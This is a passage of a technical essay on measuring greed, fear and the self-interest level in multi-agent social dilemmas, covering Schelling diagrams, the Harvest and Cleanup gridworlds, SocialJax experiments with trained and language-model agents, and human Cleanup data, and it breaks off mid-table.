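Measured fear can be too high or too low. A cooperator that dodges poorly lowers S, which raises measured fear, while defectors that fight each other inefficiently lower P, which reduces it. Garrido-Merchán stresses that a return describes a pair of policies, not either one alone. In one of his examples, a player earns 6.71 against a particular opponent but could guarantee at most 4.74 against an opponent that responds optimally.

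Leibo and colleagues have a good defence against much of this criticism, because they set out to describe how agents behave under a particular learning rule, not how an ideal player would behave. An exploit that these learners never find can't influence them. Greed measured with trained defectors may therefore be the right quantity for explaining what they do, but it is the wrong one for judging whether cooperation would survive if a more capable agent joined.

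Averaging over starting positions can also hide temptation. Suppose attacking gains 10 from half of all starting positions and loses 20 from the other half. Average greed is −5, but an agent that attacked only from the good positions would gain 5 on average. The formal definition allows for this because it requires a dilemma in only one state. The average is still right for a player who must commit to one of the two policies before the episode starts, which is how Leibo and colleagues interpret the matrix. A researcher could get more detail by starting episodes from chosen states and estimating a matrix for each.

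### The same matrix, opposite predictions

Leibo and colleagues also argue that even an accurate matrix omits an important factor, which is how hard each policy is to learn. Larger networks led to more defection in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, even though both games can produce a Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents have to learn how to cooperate or defect while learning which to do, and cooperation may be harder to learn if the partner is already defecting.

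The evidence would be stronger if the two games also matched in normalised greed and fear, which can differ greatly between two Prisoner's Dilemmas. Such a difference could explain why agents fight more in one game than in the other, but it is much less likely to explain why a larger network has opposite effects in the two games. Measuring the matrix again with larger networks might capture part of the change, since better aim would raise T in Gathering and better teamwork would raise R in Wolfpack. But this would not be a prediction, because the researcher would have to train the agents first.

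Yasir and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their Stag Hunt, where versions with the same rewards led to very different behaviour. But they report matrices only for the three versions in which agents gathered plants, so we don't know how the measured payoffs in the other five compare.

The matrix still helps explain why agents failed to cooperate. In those three versions, greed was strongly negative, so the agents had nothing to gain by abandoning a partner who hunted. The earlier formula for a Stag Hunt shows that the trained hunting policy does better than gathering if the chance that the partner is a hunter is above a threshold, which ranges from 11% to 19% across the versions. The negative greed rules out temptation, which an experimenter who saw only the low rewards might have blamed.

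## Greed and fear among many players

Four payoffs are enough to describe a game with two players, but a fishery or a polluted river involves many more players. If each of five players can follow either a cooperating or a defecting policy, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Each combination gives five payoffs, one per player, so a full table needs 160 numbers. With twelve players, it needs 49,152.

If the players are interchangeable, most of these numbers are repeats, because a player's payoff depends only on its own choice and on how many of the others cooperate. Let C(x) be what a player earns by cooperating when x of the others cooperate, and D(x) what it earns by defecting. Ten numbers, C(0) to C(4) and D(0) to D(4), then describe a five-player game. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots the two curves against x. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model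 of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) used such diagrams for learned policies, because the two-player method of Leibo and colleagues didn't extend to larger groups.

The four payoffs are at the ends of the two curves:

| | Two players | n players |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | R | C(n − 1) |
| One player cooperates alone | S | C(0) |
| One player defects alone | T | D(n − 1) |
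| Everyone defects | P | D(0) |
| Greed | T − R | D(n − 1) − C(n − 1) |
| Fear | P − S | D(0) − C(0) |
| Value of cooperation | R − P | C(n − 1) − D(0) |

Greed is the gap between the curves at the right-hand end of the diagram, where all the others cooperate, and fear is the gap at the left-hand end, where none do. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) notes that these definitions assume symmetric games. If some players are much better placed than others, a single pair of curves doesn't show the difference.

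### Which cooperators to count

The usual definition of a dilemma with many players comes from Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. They write R_c(ℓ) and R_d(ℓ) for the average payoffs of cooperating and defecting policies in a group with ℓ cooperators in total. A game with N players is a sequential social dilemma if

1. R_c(N) > R_d(0)
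2. R_c(N) > R_c(0)
3. R_d(i) > R_c(i) for sufficiently small i (fear), or for sufficiently large i (greed), or both.

These conditions don't work if read literally. R_c(0) would be the average payoff of the cooperators in a group that has none. With two players, R_d(1) > R_c(1) would compare a defector with the cooperator it is exploiting, which gives T > S instead of T > R. The Stag Hunt from the first section has T = 3 and S = 0, so it would count as a game with greed, even though nobody gains by abandoning a partner who hunts.

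The third condition makes sense if i is the number of *other* cooperators. Then R_d(1) is T and R_c(1) is R. This must be what the 2018 paper intends, because its appendix gives R_d(1) > R_c(1) as the greed in Chicken, and its diagrams plot R_c(ℓ + 1) against R_d(ℓ), which is the same comparison in terms of totals. But on this reading mutual cooperation is R_c(N − 1), and R_c(N) doesn't exist. With C and D as defined above, the conditions become

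1. C(n − 1) > D(0)
2. C(n − 1) > C(0)
3. D(x) > C(x) for x near 0 (fear), or for x near n − 1 (greed), or both.

With n = 2 these reduce to R > P, R > S, and T > R or P > S or both.

Later papers differ in which version they print. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeats the original wording, while *Predicting human cooperation* (2024) counts only the other players throughout. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has the original in its main text and the consistent version in an appendix.

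None of these lists has a counterpart to 2R > T + S, the condition that caps temptation. A game can therefore qualify even if the group would earn more when some members defect than when all cooperate.

### A linear public goods game

The simplest example is a game in which each of n players has one token and either keeps it or puts it in a pool. The pool grows by a factor k, and everyone gets an equal share of it, including those who put nothing in. So

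C(x) = k(x + 1)/n

D(x) = 1 + kx/n

With five players and k = 3, the payoffs are:

| Others who contribute (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute, C(x) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Keep, D(x) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The curves are parallel lines 0.4 apart. A contributor gives up 1 and gets back k/n of it, so the gap is 1 − k/n whatever the others do. Greed and fear are therefore equal, as in the donation game. The value of cooperation is k − 1, because everyone ends up with k if all contribute and with 1 if nobody does. Normalised greed and normalised fear are both

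(1 − k/n)/(k − 1).

For n = 5, normalised greed is 0.2 when k = 3 and 0.6 when k = 2. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional laboratory version, which has four players and k = 1.6. Its normalised greed is 1, which makes it a much harsher dilemma than either five-player case.

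The game is a dilemma only if k lies between 1 and n. If k is 6 and n is 5, a contributed token returns 1.2 to its contributor, so everyone should contribute. But in any mixed group, a player who keeps the token ends up 1 ahead of a player who contributes, because both receive the same share of the pool. Anyone who compared cooperators with defectors in the same group, as the literal conditions require, would therefore wrongly conclude that the game has greed and fear.

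Adding players can strengthen the temptation, depending on whether the benefit grows with the group. If k stays at 3 and the group grows from five to ten, greed rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and normalised greed from 0.2 to 0.35. If k doubles along with the group, greed stays at 0.4 while the value of cooperation rises from 2 to 5, so normalised greed falls to 0.08. In the grid model of Weng and Lee, each agent plays the same four two-player games however large the population is, so extra agents don't change greed. Population size also had little effect on the level of exploration at which cooperation collapsed in that model.

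### What the ends of the curves leave out

Two games can have the same greed, fear and value of cooperation and still differ in the middle of the diagram. Suppose each of five players keeps a token or gives it up, and everyone receives 3 if at least three players give theirs up.

| Others who contribute (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute, C(x) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Keep, D(x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

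The payoffs at the ends are 3, 0, 4 and 1, the same as in the cap game, so normalised greed and fear are both 0.5. But when exactly two others contribute, a player earns 3 by contributing and 1 by free-riding. Three contributors and two free-riders therefore form an equilibrium, whereas the cap game's only equilibrium is mutual defection.

The minimum viable coalition captures part of this. It is the smallest number of cooperators who all do better than if everyone defected. This number is three in the threshold game. In the linear game with five players, it is two when k = 3 and three when k = 2. According to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, dilemmas that need a larger coalition generally take more coordination to resolve.

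The rules of a gridworld can also change the middle of the curves. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) plots these curves for a Stag Hunt with four hunters. With one stag, hunting it becomes risky again once there are more than two cooperators, since some of them may miss out. With two stags, cooperators' payoffs rise with the number of cooperators.

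### The rules of Harvest and Cleanup

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues introduced two five-player gridworld games, Harvest (a commons dilemma) and Cleanup (a public goods dilemma), to test whether inequity-averse agents would cooperate. In both games, an apple gives a reward of 1, and players can fire a beam that subtracts 1 from their own reward and 50 from the reward of the player it hits.

In Harvest, an apple grows back faster if there are other apples within two squares of it. If a player strips an area completely, nothing grows there again until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Cooperating means leaving apples alone where few remain. Researchers have used at least three sets of regrowth probabilities per step:

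| Apples nearby | Perolat and colleagues (2017) | Harvest (2018) | SocialJax (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

In the 2018 version, a new apple takes 20 steps on average to grow on an empty square with three apples nearby, 50 steps with two, and 200 steps with one. In SocialJax, the corresponding times are 40, 200 and 1,000 steps, so careless picking does more lasting damage there.

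In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only if a river elsewhere on the map is clean enough. A new unit of waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 per step until waste covers 40% of it, and at that level no apples grow. Each episode starts at that level, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans. Just to stop the river getting dirtier, players have to remove one unit of waste every two steps on average, and a player at the river can't pick apples.

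The appendix to the 2018 paper gives the probability of a new apple as 0.125x, where x is the share of the river that waste covers. This formula runs the wrong way. It would give no apples in a clean river and the most, 0.05, in a saturated one, whereas the main text has waste reducing growth linearly until it stops. The 2025 paper by Hughes and colleagues prints a version that works:

probability = p × (h − x)/(h − l)

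Here h is the level of waste at which growth stops, l is the level at which growth reaches its maximum, and p is that maximum. Their agents played with p = 0.03, h = 0.32 and l = 0, so apples grow at half the maximum rate when the river is 16% waste. The formula in SocialJax is algebraically the same, but the accompanying text calls the level at which growth stops the lower of the two thresholds. It has to be the higher one, because otherwise the effect would be reversed again. The 2018 paper doesn't make clear what its maximum rate was. A clean river gives a rate of 0.05 if 0.125 is the slope, or 0.125 if that is the maximum.

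### Making agents cooperate or defect

A Schelling diagram needs players who reliably cooperate and others who reliably defect. Leibo and colleagues sorted trained policies by where they had trained or how they behaved. Hughes and colleagues instead changed the game for some players before training. In Harvest, the cooperators couldn't pick apples where few were left. In Cleanup, the defectors couldn't clean, and the cooperators received a small reward for the group's success to encourage cleaning.

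Both games met the conditions for a dilemma, and the 2025 paper reports that Cleanup met them through greed.

This approach avoids disputes over what separates a cooperator from a defector, but it affects the curves. A Harvest cooperator has to leave the last apples in a patch even when a defector is about to take them. A more flexible cooperator would take them first, so the forced cooperator probably has a lower C(0) and therefore a higher measured fear. In Cleanup, the cooperators are only encouraged to clean. If they clean too little, the orchard produces less for everyone, and the diagram understates the value of cooperation.

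### Group size as a temptation in Harvest

The regrowth table is the same for any number of players, but the number of players determines who bears the loss from an empty patch. Suppose a player who takes an apple gains 1 now, but the group loses 3 apples later. A player alone on the map bears the whole loss, for a net loss of 2, and so leaves the apple. If five players share the loss equally, the player who takes the apple gains 1 and loses 0.6, for a net gain of 0.4, while the other four lose 0.6 each.

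This is the linear public goods game with n = 5 and k = 3. A player who leaves the apple gives up 1 so that the group can share 3, which means greed is again 0.4 and normalised greed is 0.2. In general, greed is 1 − c/n for a future cost c, so it is positive when there are more than c players. Perolat and colleagues explain that economists describe commons dilemmas in the same way, with people taking more as long as their share of the cost is less than what they gain.

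Discounting makes the temptation stronger. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of 3 that arrives 110 steps later counts for just under 1 now, so even a player with no rivals would take the apple.

Perolat and colleagues' results are consistent with this reasoning. A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, but a group on a larger map did worse as it learned. After about 900 episodes, the agents had become so good at finding apples that the supply began to collapse. At the worst point, apples ran out about halfway through an episode, and the group collected less than half as many as it had when its members moved at random. The maps also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group size.

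The later stage of training gives better evidence. Agents in this version had a beam that removed a player for 25 steps, as in Gathering. From about episode 1,500 they used it more and more, so fewer agents were harvesting at any time, and total returns recovered to slightly above their original level. Without the beam, groups often used up the apples before the end of the episode. In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire the beam. It drove the others out of part of the map and harvested that part sustainably, as we would expect of a player that suffers all the losses that its own harvesting causes.

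The same researchers drew a Schelling diagram for the choice between a policy that uses the beam and one that doesn't. After 3,000 episodes, using the beam gave a player a higher return whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to fire. But total returns were highest when seven players didn't fire, rather than twelve, so peaceful behaviour is not the same as cooperation in this game. After only 500 episodes, each additional peaceful player lowered everyone's returns. Greed in a game like this therefore depends on both the rules and how long the agents have trained.

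More recent experiments also vary the number of players. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), groups of inequity-averse agents collected 820 apples in Cleanup with three members and 345 with seven. Agents in the larger group also compare themselves with more neighbours, so we can't attribute the whole drop to temptation. In a version of Harvest with nine agents, all but one of the methods that gave agents social preferences collapsed.

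### People playing Cleanup

In 2025, Hughes and colleagues tested whether Cleanup is a dilemma for people, using data that first appeared in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021). The 120 participants played in groups of five, for 14 episodes of about two minutes each. In half of the episodes, they could tell one another apart and see how much each person had cleaned. To allow for human reaction times, the researchers changed the settings so that waste appeared with probability 0.6, apples grew at the full rate until waste covered 30% of the river, and growth stopped at 60% coverage.

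Nobody told the participants to cooperate or defect, so the researchers classified them afterwards. A person who cleaned for at least 76 steps in an episode counted as a cooperator, a cut-off that came from a statistical method for finding natural breaks in data. These are the average numbers of apples that a player ate:

| | All others cooperate | All others defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 372.2 | 150.0 |
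| Defect | 465.5 | 109.6 |

Greed is 93.3 apples, fear is −40.4 and the value of cooperation is 262.6. Normalised greed is therefore 0.36 and normalised fear −0.15, which makes the game a form of Chicken. The researchers' one-sided t-tests supported the first two conditions and the greed condition, but not the fear condition. The difference for fear was clearly in the opposite direction (t = −4.2), because a person who cleaned while nobody else did ate more apples than people did when nobody cleaned.

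If the gap between the curves changes steadily from −40.4 to 93.3, it crosses zero between one and two other cleaners. Two cleaners and three free-riders would then be an equilibrium. The groups that did best took turns at the river. Groups earned about a quarter more when players could recognise one another.

These figures come from people who chose their own behaviour, so they may reflect more than the incentives. Groups in which all five people cleaned may have contained better players. A "defector" could also have cleaned for up to 75 steps, which would raise the payoff for mutual defection. Each group played 14 times, so the episodes aren't independent and the tests probably overstate how certain the results are. This overstatement matters little for greed and the value of cooperation, where the differences are large.

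The paper also reports that each step of cleaning above the group's average went with 0.97 fewer apples than the average. This doesn't establish greed, because it compares players within a group, and free-riders can eat more than cleaners even where cleaning benefits the cleaner. Groups that cleaned more also ate more, by 3.69 apples per person for each extra step in the group's average. Suppose we treat both relationships as causal. When one of five players cleans for an extra step, that player's cleaning rises by 0.8 steps relative to the average, which loses them 0.97 × 0.8 = 0.78 apples. The average itself rises by 0.2 steps, which gains them 3.69/5 = 0.74, so the net loss is 0.04. We would expect an average effect this close to zero if cleaning benefits the cleaner when few others clean and doesn't when most do.

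### Nine games in SocialJax

SocialJax is a collection of nine games, including the Coin Game, Cleanup and three maps of Harvest, written to run on graphics processors. Guo and colleagues estimate that it runs a billion steps of the Coin Game in under three hours, compared with about 150 and 1,300 hours for two older setups. This speed makes it practical to draw diagrams for many games with the same method. They trained cooperators on the whole group's reward and defectors on each agent's own reward, and averaged the payoffs over 30 episodes.

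This table sets what they report from the diagrams beside the type of dilemma that their appendix assigns to each game:

| Game | Players | Main incentive to defect | Type in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 2 | Fear | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Harvest (three maps) | 7 | Fear | Tragedy of the commons |
| Cleanup | 7 | Greed | Tragedy of the commons |
| Coop Mining | 6 | Greed | Stag Hunt |
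| Mushrooms | 5 | Fear | Chicken |
| Gift Refinement | 5 | Fear | Stag Hunt |
| Prisoner's Dilemma Arena | 5 | Greed | Prisoner's Dilemma |

In several rows, the game type conflicts with the listed incentive. Coop Mining is listed as a Stag Hunt whose main incentive is greed, although greed is negative in a Stag Hunt, and Mushrooms is listed as Chicken with fear, although fear is negative in Chicken. Coop Mining shows how this can happen. Gold pays 8 to each of the two to four players who mine it together, and iron pays 1 to a player working alone, so the rewards look like those of a Stag Hunt. But cooperators ignore the iron, which leaves more of it for a defector. The appendix seems to classify games by their rewards, while the diagrams reflect what trained agents earn.

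The Coin Game is harder to explain. The paper groups it with games in which a player does better by cooperating if everyone else does, which would make greed negative. But the game's rules make greed positive, and it was positive for the agents that Lerer and Peysakhovich trained. Either the SocialJax defectors were poor at exploiting a cooperator or the paper's description is too imprecise for this game.

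Harvest belongs to the same group, and its result is more believable. On the open map, a single defector takes the last apples in patch after patch and badly hurts everyone, itself included. In the earlier sum, the future loss c could be greater than 7, so even a seventh of it would outweigh the apple. But these defectors learned to harvest among other defectors, where leaving an apple gives it to somebody else. A selfish agent trained among six cooperators might learn to take a little more than its share without destroying the patches, and greed would then be positive. As with two players, measuring greed with one kind of defector can miss a better way to defect.

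In Cleanup, apples need at least three cooperators to grow. Fewer than three may need to clean, because a team that trains on a shared reward can divide the work, and some of its cooperators may mostly pick apples. Agents that trained on their own reward had a return of about 0, compared with 970 for those that trained on the group's. With fewer than three cooperators, a player earns nothing whether it cleans or not, so an independent learner has no reward to learn from. Greed does not explain this failure, because greed is the gain from defecting when the others cooperate, and these agents never reached mutual cooperation.

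### Games with varying rules

Guo and colleagues published an extension, OpenSocialJax, in October 2026. It draws new rules for each episode from about 60 million possibilities in its version of Harvest and 58 million in its version of Cleanup. In Harvest, the colour and ripeness of an apple determine how much it is worth and how fast it grows back. In Cleanup, players have to discover which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. The players are language models. They are not given the rules at the start, and they keep notes over five attempts of up to 400 steps.

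For the Schelling diagrams, copies of one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, played all five roles. Some copies had instructions to care about the whole group, and the others to care only about their own score. In Harvest, defecting scored higher than cooperating for every number of other cooperators, so the game had both greed and fear. Cleanup had greed but no fear, as in the human data. The instructions are a weaker guarantee of cooperation than the restrictions of 2018, since a model instructed to help the group may be unable to. The greed in Harvest also contradicts the SocialJax result. One possible reason is that in this version, apples that rot on the tree grow back even with no other apples nearby, which limits how much a defector can hurt its own score.

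Each point in these diagrams averages over only three sets of rules, so the diagrams don't show how greed changes with the speed of regrowth. For groups of more than two agents, there still seems to be no controlled comparison that varies regrowth or pollution while keeping the map and the agents the same.

The presence or absence of fear did match what happened when five different models played together. In Cleanup, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning after two others had almost stopped. The orchard stayed productive, but Claude earned far less than in a team of its own copies. In Harvest, Claude noted that the apples it left mostly went to others, and it stopped leaving them to regrow.

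## The self-interest level of a dilemma

Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow in Harvest because the other players ate most of them. If it had received part of what the others earned, it would have had a reason to carry on. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) builds a measure on this idea. Before the game, all the players sign a contract to hand over a fixed proportion of their earnings to the others. The more they hand over, the less any of them can gain by acting selfishly. The self-interest level is the largest share they can keep while cooperating is still best for each of them, whatever the others do, so a low level means a strong temptation to act selfishly.

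Under this contract, called reward exchange, each of n players keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. A player whose own reward is r ends up with

s × r + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards).

Players transfer no reward when s = 1, and each ends up with the group's average reward when s = 1/n. In the second case, each player does best by making the total reward as large as possible. If cooperation always raises the total, s = 1/n is enough to make everyone cooperate. The self-interest level, s*, therefore lies between 1/n and 1.

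### Two players

With two players, we can find s* from R, S, T and P. A player who exploits a cooperator keeps sT and receives (1 − s)S from the partner. If both cooperate, they exchange equal amounts and each still has R. Cooperating with a cooperator is therefore at least as good as defecting if

R ≥ sT + (1 − s)S, which means s ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(T − S).

Against a defector, a cooperator keeps sS and receives (1 − s)T, while a player who defects too ends up with P. Cooperating is at least as good if

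sS + (1 − s)T ≥ P, which means s ≤ 1 − (P − S)/(T − S).

Both conditions have to hold, so the larger of greed and fear sets the limit:

s* = 1 − max(greed, fear)/(T − S).

In the cap game, greed and fear are both 1 and T − S is 4, so s* is 3/4. If Bill ends up with both caps, worth 4, he gives Rose 1 and keeps 3, the same as he would have had from a swap. In the Chicken and Stag Hunt games from the first section, the larger of greed and fear is 1 and T − S is 3, so s* is 2/3 in both. Willis and colleagues report the same values. At exactly s*, the players are indifferent, so cooperation is strictly better only if they keep slightly less.

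The greed condition can be written as s(T − R) ≤ (1 − s)(R − S). The left side is the part of the gain that a defector keeps, and the right side is its share of the partner's loss. So s* depends on both the defector's gain and the harm it does to its partner. Raising S in the cap game from 0 to 0.5 halves fear, but it also lowers s* from 0.75 to 0.71, because an exploited cooperator now loses less.

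Raising T from 4 to 5 lowers s* to 0.6, and raising it to 6 lowers s* to 0.5, the lowest possible value for two players. T = 6 is also the maximum temptation. At this value, exploiting a cooperator no longer reduces the pair's total payoff, so even players who split their payoffs equally lose nothing by exploiting each other.

Repeating the game a known number of times does not change s*, according to Willis and colleagues. Nothing that players do in the last round can affect later play, so they need the full exchange to cooperate in that round, and the same then applies to each earlier round. The self-interest level does not include the effect of retaliation when there is no known last round. In the cap game, the threat of retaliation can then support cooperation with no exchange if the discount factor is at least 1/3.

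### What one number loses

Because s* depends on the larger of greed and fear, it doesn't show which of them is the problem. Chicken and the Stag Hunt have the same s*, although Chicken has only greed and the Stag Hunt has only fear. The two Prisoner's Dilemmas that had the same K-index as the cap game also share an s*. One has greed of 1.8 and fear of 0.2, the other has the reverse, and T − S is 4 in both, so s* is 0.55 for each. Unlike K, s* does separate them from the cap game.

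A simple remedy would be to report the two limits separately. In the game with a greed of 1.8, players must keep no more than 0.55 to remove the gain from exploiting a cooperator, but they could keep 0.95 and still gain nothing by defecting against a defector. In the other game, exchanging 5% is enough to remove greed, and the rest of the exchange is needed only because of fear.

### Public goods

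In the linear public goods game, a contributor gives up a token and every player receives k/n from the pool. With reward exchange, the contributor bears only a share s of the cost. Its benefit is still k/n, because everyone receives the same amount from the pool and exchanging equal amounts changes nothing. Contributing is therefore worthwhile if s is below k/n, so

s* = k/n.

For five players, s* is 0.6 when k = 3 and 0.4 when k = 2. The traditional laboratory game, with four players and k = 1.6, also has an s* of 0.4, although its normalised greed is 1, compared with 0.6 for the five-player game with k = 2. These two games have the same s* because it depends only on how much a token returns to its contributor, which is 0.4 in both. Normalised greed also depends on how much the whole group gains, which is less in the laboratory game.

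Cooperation can also come in stages. In an example from their 2025 paper on Markov games, Willis and colleagues let the pool multiply contributions by k₁ up to a limit and by a smaller k₂ above it. With k₁ = 3 and k₂ = 2, five players contribute nothing if they keep more than 0.6 of their rewards, contribute up to the limit if they keep between 0.4 and 0.6, and contribute everything if they keep less than 0.4. The self-interest level s* is the threshold for full cooperation, here 0.4, so players who keep more than s* may still cooperate a good deal.

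### Sharing with the players who matter

Reward exchange is wasteful if a player's reward depends on only some of the others. Willis and colleagues therefore also define a general self-interest level, g*, for the case where each player can decide how much to give to each other player. Each row of a transfer matrix lists the shares into which one player divides its reward. The shares in a row add up to 1, and the diagonal entry is the share that the player keeps. g* is the largest value that the smallest diagonal entry can have among all the matrices that make cooperation best for everyone.

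Two three-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma illustrate the difference. In both, a player who defects earns 1, and a player who cooperates creates a reward of 3 for others. In the symmetrical version, each of the other two players receives 1.5. In the cyclical version, the next player in the circle receives the whole 3.

Under reward exchange, a player receives (1 − s)/2 of each of the others' rewards. Defecting raises a player's own reward by 1, of which it keeps s, and lowers the others' combined reward by 3. The defector therefore loses 3(1 − s)/2, regardless of how the 3 would have been divided among the others. The gain and loss are equal at s = 3/5, so s* is 3/5 in both games.

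In the cyclical game, players can do better by passing reward only to the person whose cooperation benefits them. If each keeps 3/4 and passes 1/4 to that person, a defector gains 3/4 and loses 1/4 of 3, also 3/4. So g* is 3/4, as in the two-player game. Targeting transfers this way doesn't help in the symmetrical game. To want to cooperate, a player who keeps a share t needs shares in the other two players' rewards that add up to at least t/1.5. If everyone keeps t, they have 3(1 − t) in total to give away, so 3t/1.5 can't exceed 3(1 − t) and t can't exceed 3/5.

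The gap widens with more players. If the cooperator's 3 is divided equally among all the others, both levels are 3/(n + 2), which is 0.25 for ten players. In a circle, g* stays at 0.75 however many players there are. If influence halves with each step around the circle, g* falls towards 3/7 as the number of players grows. This suggests that a large group need not be a hard case if each member depends on only a few others.

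Finding g* for an arbitrary payoff table is a linear programming problem, but the table grows exponentially with the number of players. For one family of games, the calculation took 0.02 seconds with eight players and 86 seconds with 17.

### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, had already proposed a similar measure. They add α times the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff and look for the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total is a Nash equilibrium. This α is the selfishness level, so here a higher number means a harder dilemma. To calculate it, they divide what a player gains by deviating from the best outcome by what the group loses. For a two-player dilemma with greed, this gives

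α = (T − R)/(2R − T − S).

Without greed, α is 0, because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. The last two games in the table have R = 3 and P = 1.

| Game | Greed | Fear | s* | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap game | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Chicken | 1 | −1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | −1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| T = 4.8, S = 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 4.5 |
| T = 3.2, S = −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

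The selfishness level distinguishes games with the same s* because it reflects greed and not fear. It is therefore a better measure than s* of temptation in the narrow sense, but a worse guide to whether players will cooperate, since by this measure the Stag Hunt poses no problem.

If greed is at least as large as fear, we can convert one measure into the other. An α gives other players' rewards the same relative weight as a reward exchange with

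s = (1 + α)/(1 + nα).

For the cap game this is 1.5/2 = 0.75. In the linear public goods game, α is (1 − k/n)/(k − 1), which is exactly normalised greed. But the conversion depends on n, so the two measures can differ on how group size affects the dilemma. Apt and Schäfer study a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator pays 1 and gives, say, 3 to *each* of the others. Going from two players to ten lowers α from 0.5 to 0.04, and they conclude that the dilemma becomes less acute, but s* stays at 0.75. If the 3 is instead divided among the others, α stays at 0.5 and s* falls to 0.25. It isn't obvious which measure is right about group size, so anyone claiming that large groups are harder should specify the measure.

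Apt and Schäfer also prove that a game can have any selfishness level and any ratio between the best possible total and the total in the best equilibrium, so how much a group loses through selfishness doesn't determine how much sharing it would need. The selfishness level is infinite for a textbook tragedy of the commons, where players choose any amount to take. If players are at the best total and one of them takes slightly more, that player's gain is larger than the group's loss, and the ratio of gain to loss grows without limit as the extra amount shrinks.

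*The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) gives the two-player formula as (T − R)/(2R − T), which is right only if S = 0. For Chicken it gives 0.5 instead of 1. The paper also proposes a version for Markov games, which takes the highest selfishness level over all the states where players face a dilemma. One state with a severe temptation would then determine the result for the whole game, however rarely players reach it. For Cleanup and Harvest, the paper doesn't calculate this value but sets α by hand, and it reports a noticeable improvement at α = 100. With five players, each agent then keeps 0.2016 of its own reward, which is practically a team reward, so the experiment doesn't locate a threshold.

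### Stricter definitions

Willis and colleagues define a social dilemma more narrowly than the four inequalities do. A player who switches to cooperation must raise the total payoff whatever the others do, everyone must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and each player must gain by defecting in at least one situation. They call the dilemma strict if a player always gains by defecting, and partial otherwise. The Prisoner's Dilemma is strict, while Chicken and the Stag Hunt are partial.

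For two players, the condition on the total means 2R > T + S > 2P. Kitts and colleagues imposed the same two limits in their network simulations, and s* is above 1/2 exactly when both hold. The gridworld Stag Hunt of Yasir and colleagues fails the second limit, because a lone hunter gets 3 less than it would by gathering and does nothing for its partner. The formula gives s* = 0 for the rewards stated in the game's rules, since no amount of sharing makes hunting alone worthwhile when it benefits neither player.

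Willis and colleagues also set a higher standard for resolving a dilemma than Apt and Schäfer, who require only that a best outcome be an equilibrium. Willis and colleagues require it to be dominant, so that players will choose it whatever they expect the others to do. They show why with a game called Too Many Cooks in Prison, which is the symmetrical three-player game with 1 subtracted from everyone's payoff if all three choose the same action. The total is now highest when exactly one player defects. At s = 3/5, each of the three outcomes with one defector is an equilibrium, but the players still don't know who should defect, and if two of them do, the total falls. The players can avoid this by naming the defector in advance and using an unequal transfer matrix, but then someone has to give away 8/11 of their reward.

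The drawback of this stricter approach is that it excludes games that other researchers treat as dilemmas. The five-player threshold game from the previous section doesn't qualify, because a fourth contributor gives up 1 and adds nothing. Willis and colleagues regard such cases as a mixture of a social dilemma and a coordination problem. This seems reasonable, although many real public goods, such as a bridge, have such a threshold.

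### Estimating the level in a Markov game

In 2025, Willis and colleagues extended the measure to games without a payoff table. They looked for the largest s at which independent agents earn about as much in total as agents with a team reward. They used three Melting Pot games: Commons Harvest and Clean Up, which are seven-player versions of Harvest and Cleanup, and the five-player Externality Mushrooms. Each agent learned with PPO and had its own neural network, so that agents could take on different roles.

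Agents trained on a reduced s from the start might cooperate merely because they never learned to be selfish. The researchers therefore made the test harder:

1. Train one agent alone, then add players one at a time until the game is full. Each agent keeps all of its own reward.
2. Continue training the same agents while lowering s in nine steps. In the seven-player games, s goes from 0.77 down to 0.14, which is 1/7.
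3. Compare the total reward at the end of each step, using five runs with different random seeds.

Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps. If agents that start out selfish end up cooperating, selfish play is presumably not stable at that value of s. In Clean Up, the researchers also scaled the growth of apples and pollution to the number of players, because a single agent can't clean as fast as the river normally gets dirty.

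The comparison used Dunnett's test, a statistical method for comparing several groups with one reference group. Here the reference was the s with the highest average total. The estimate of s* is the largest s whose total was not significantly lower, with a significance threshold of p = 0.1. These are the results near the threshold:

| s | Commons Harvest: mean total | p | Clean Up: mean total | p |
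|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | 0.01 | | |
| 0.33 | 295 | 0.01 | 3,646 | 0.00 |
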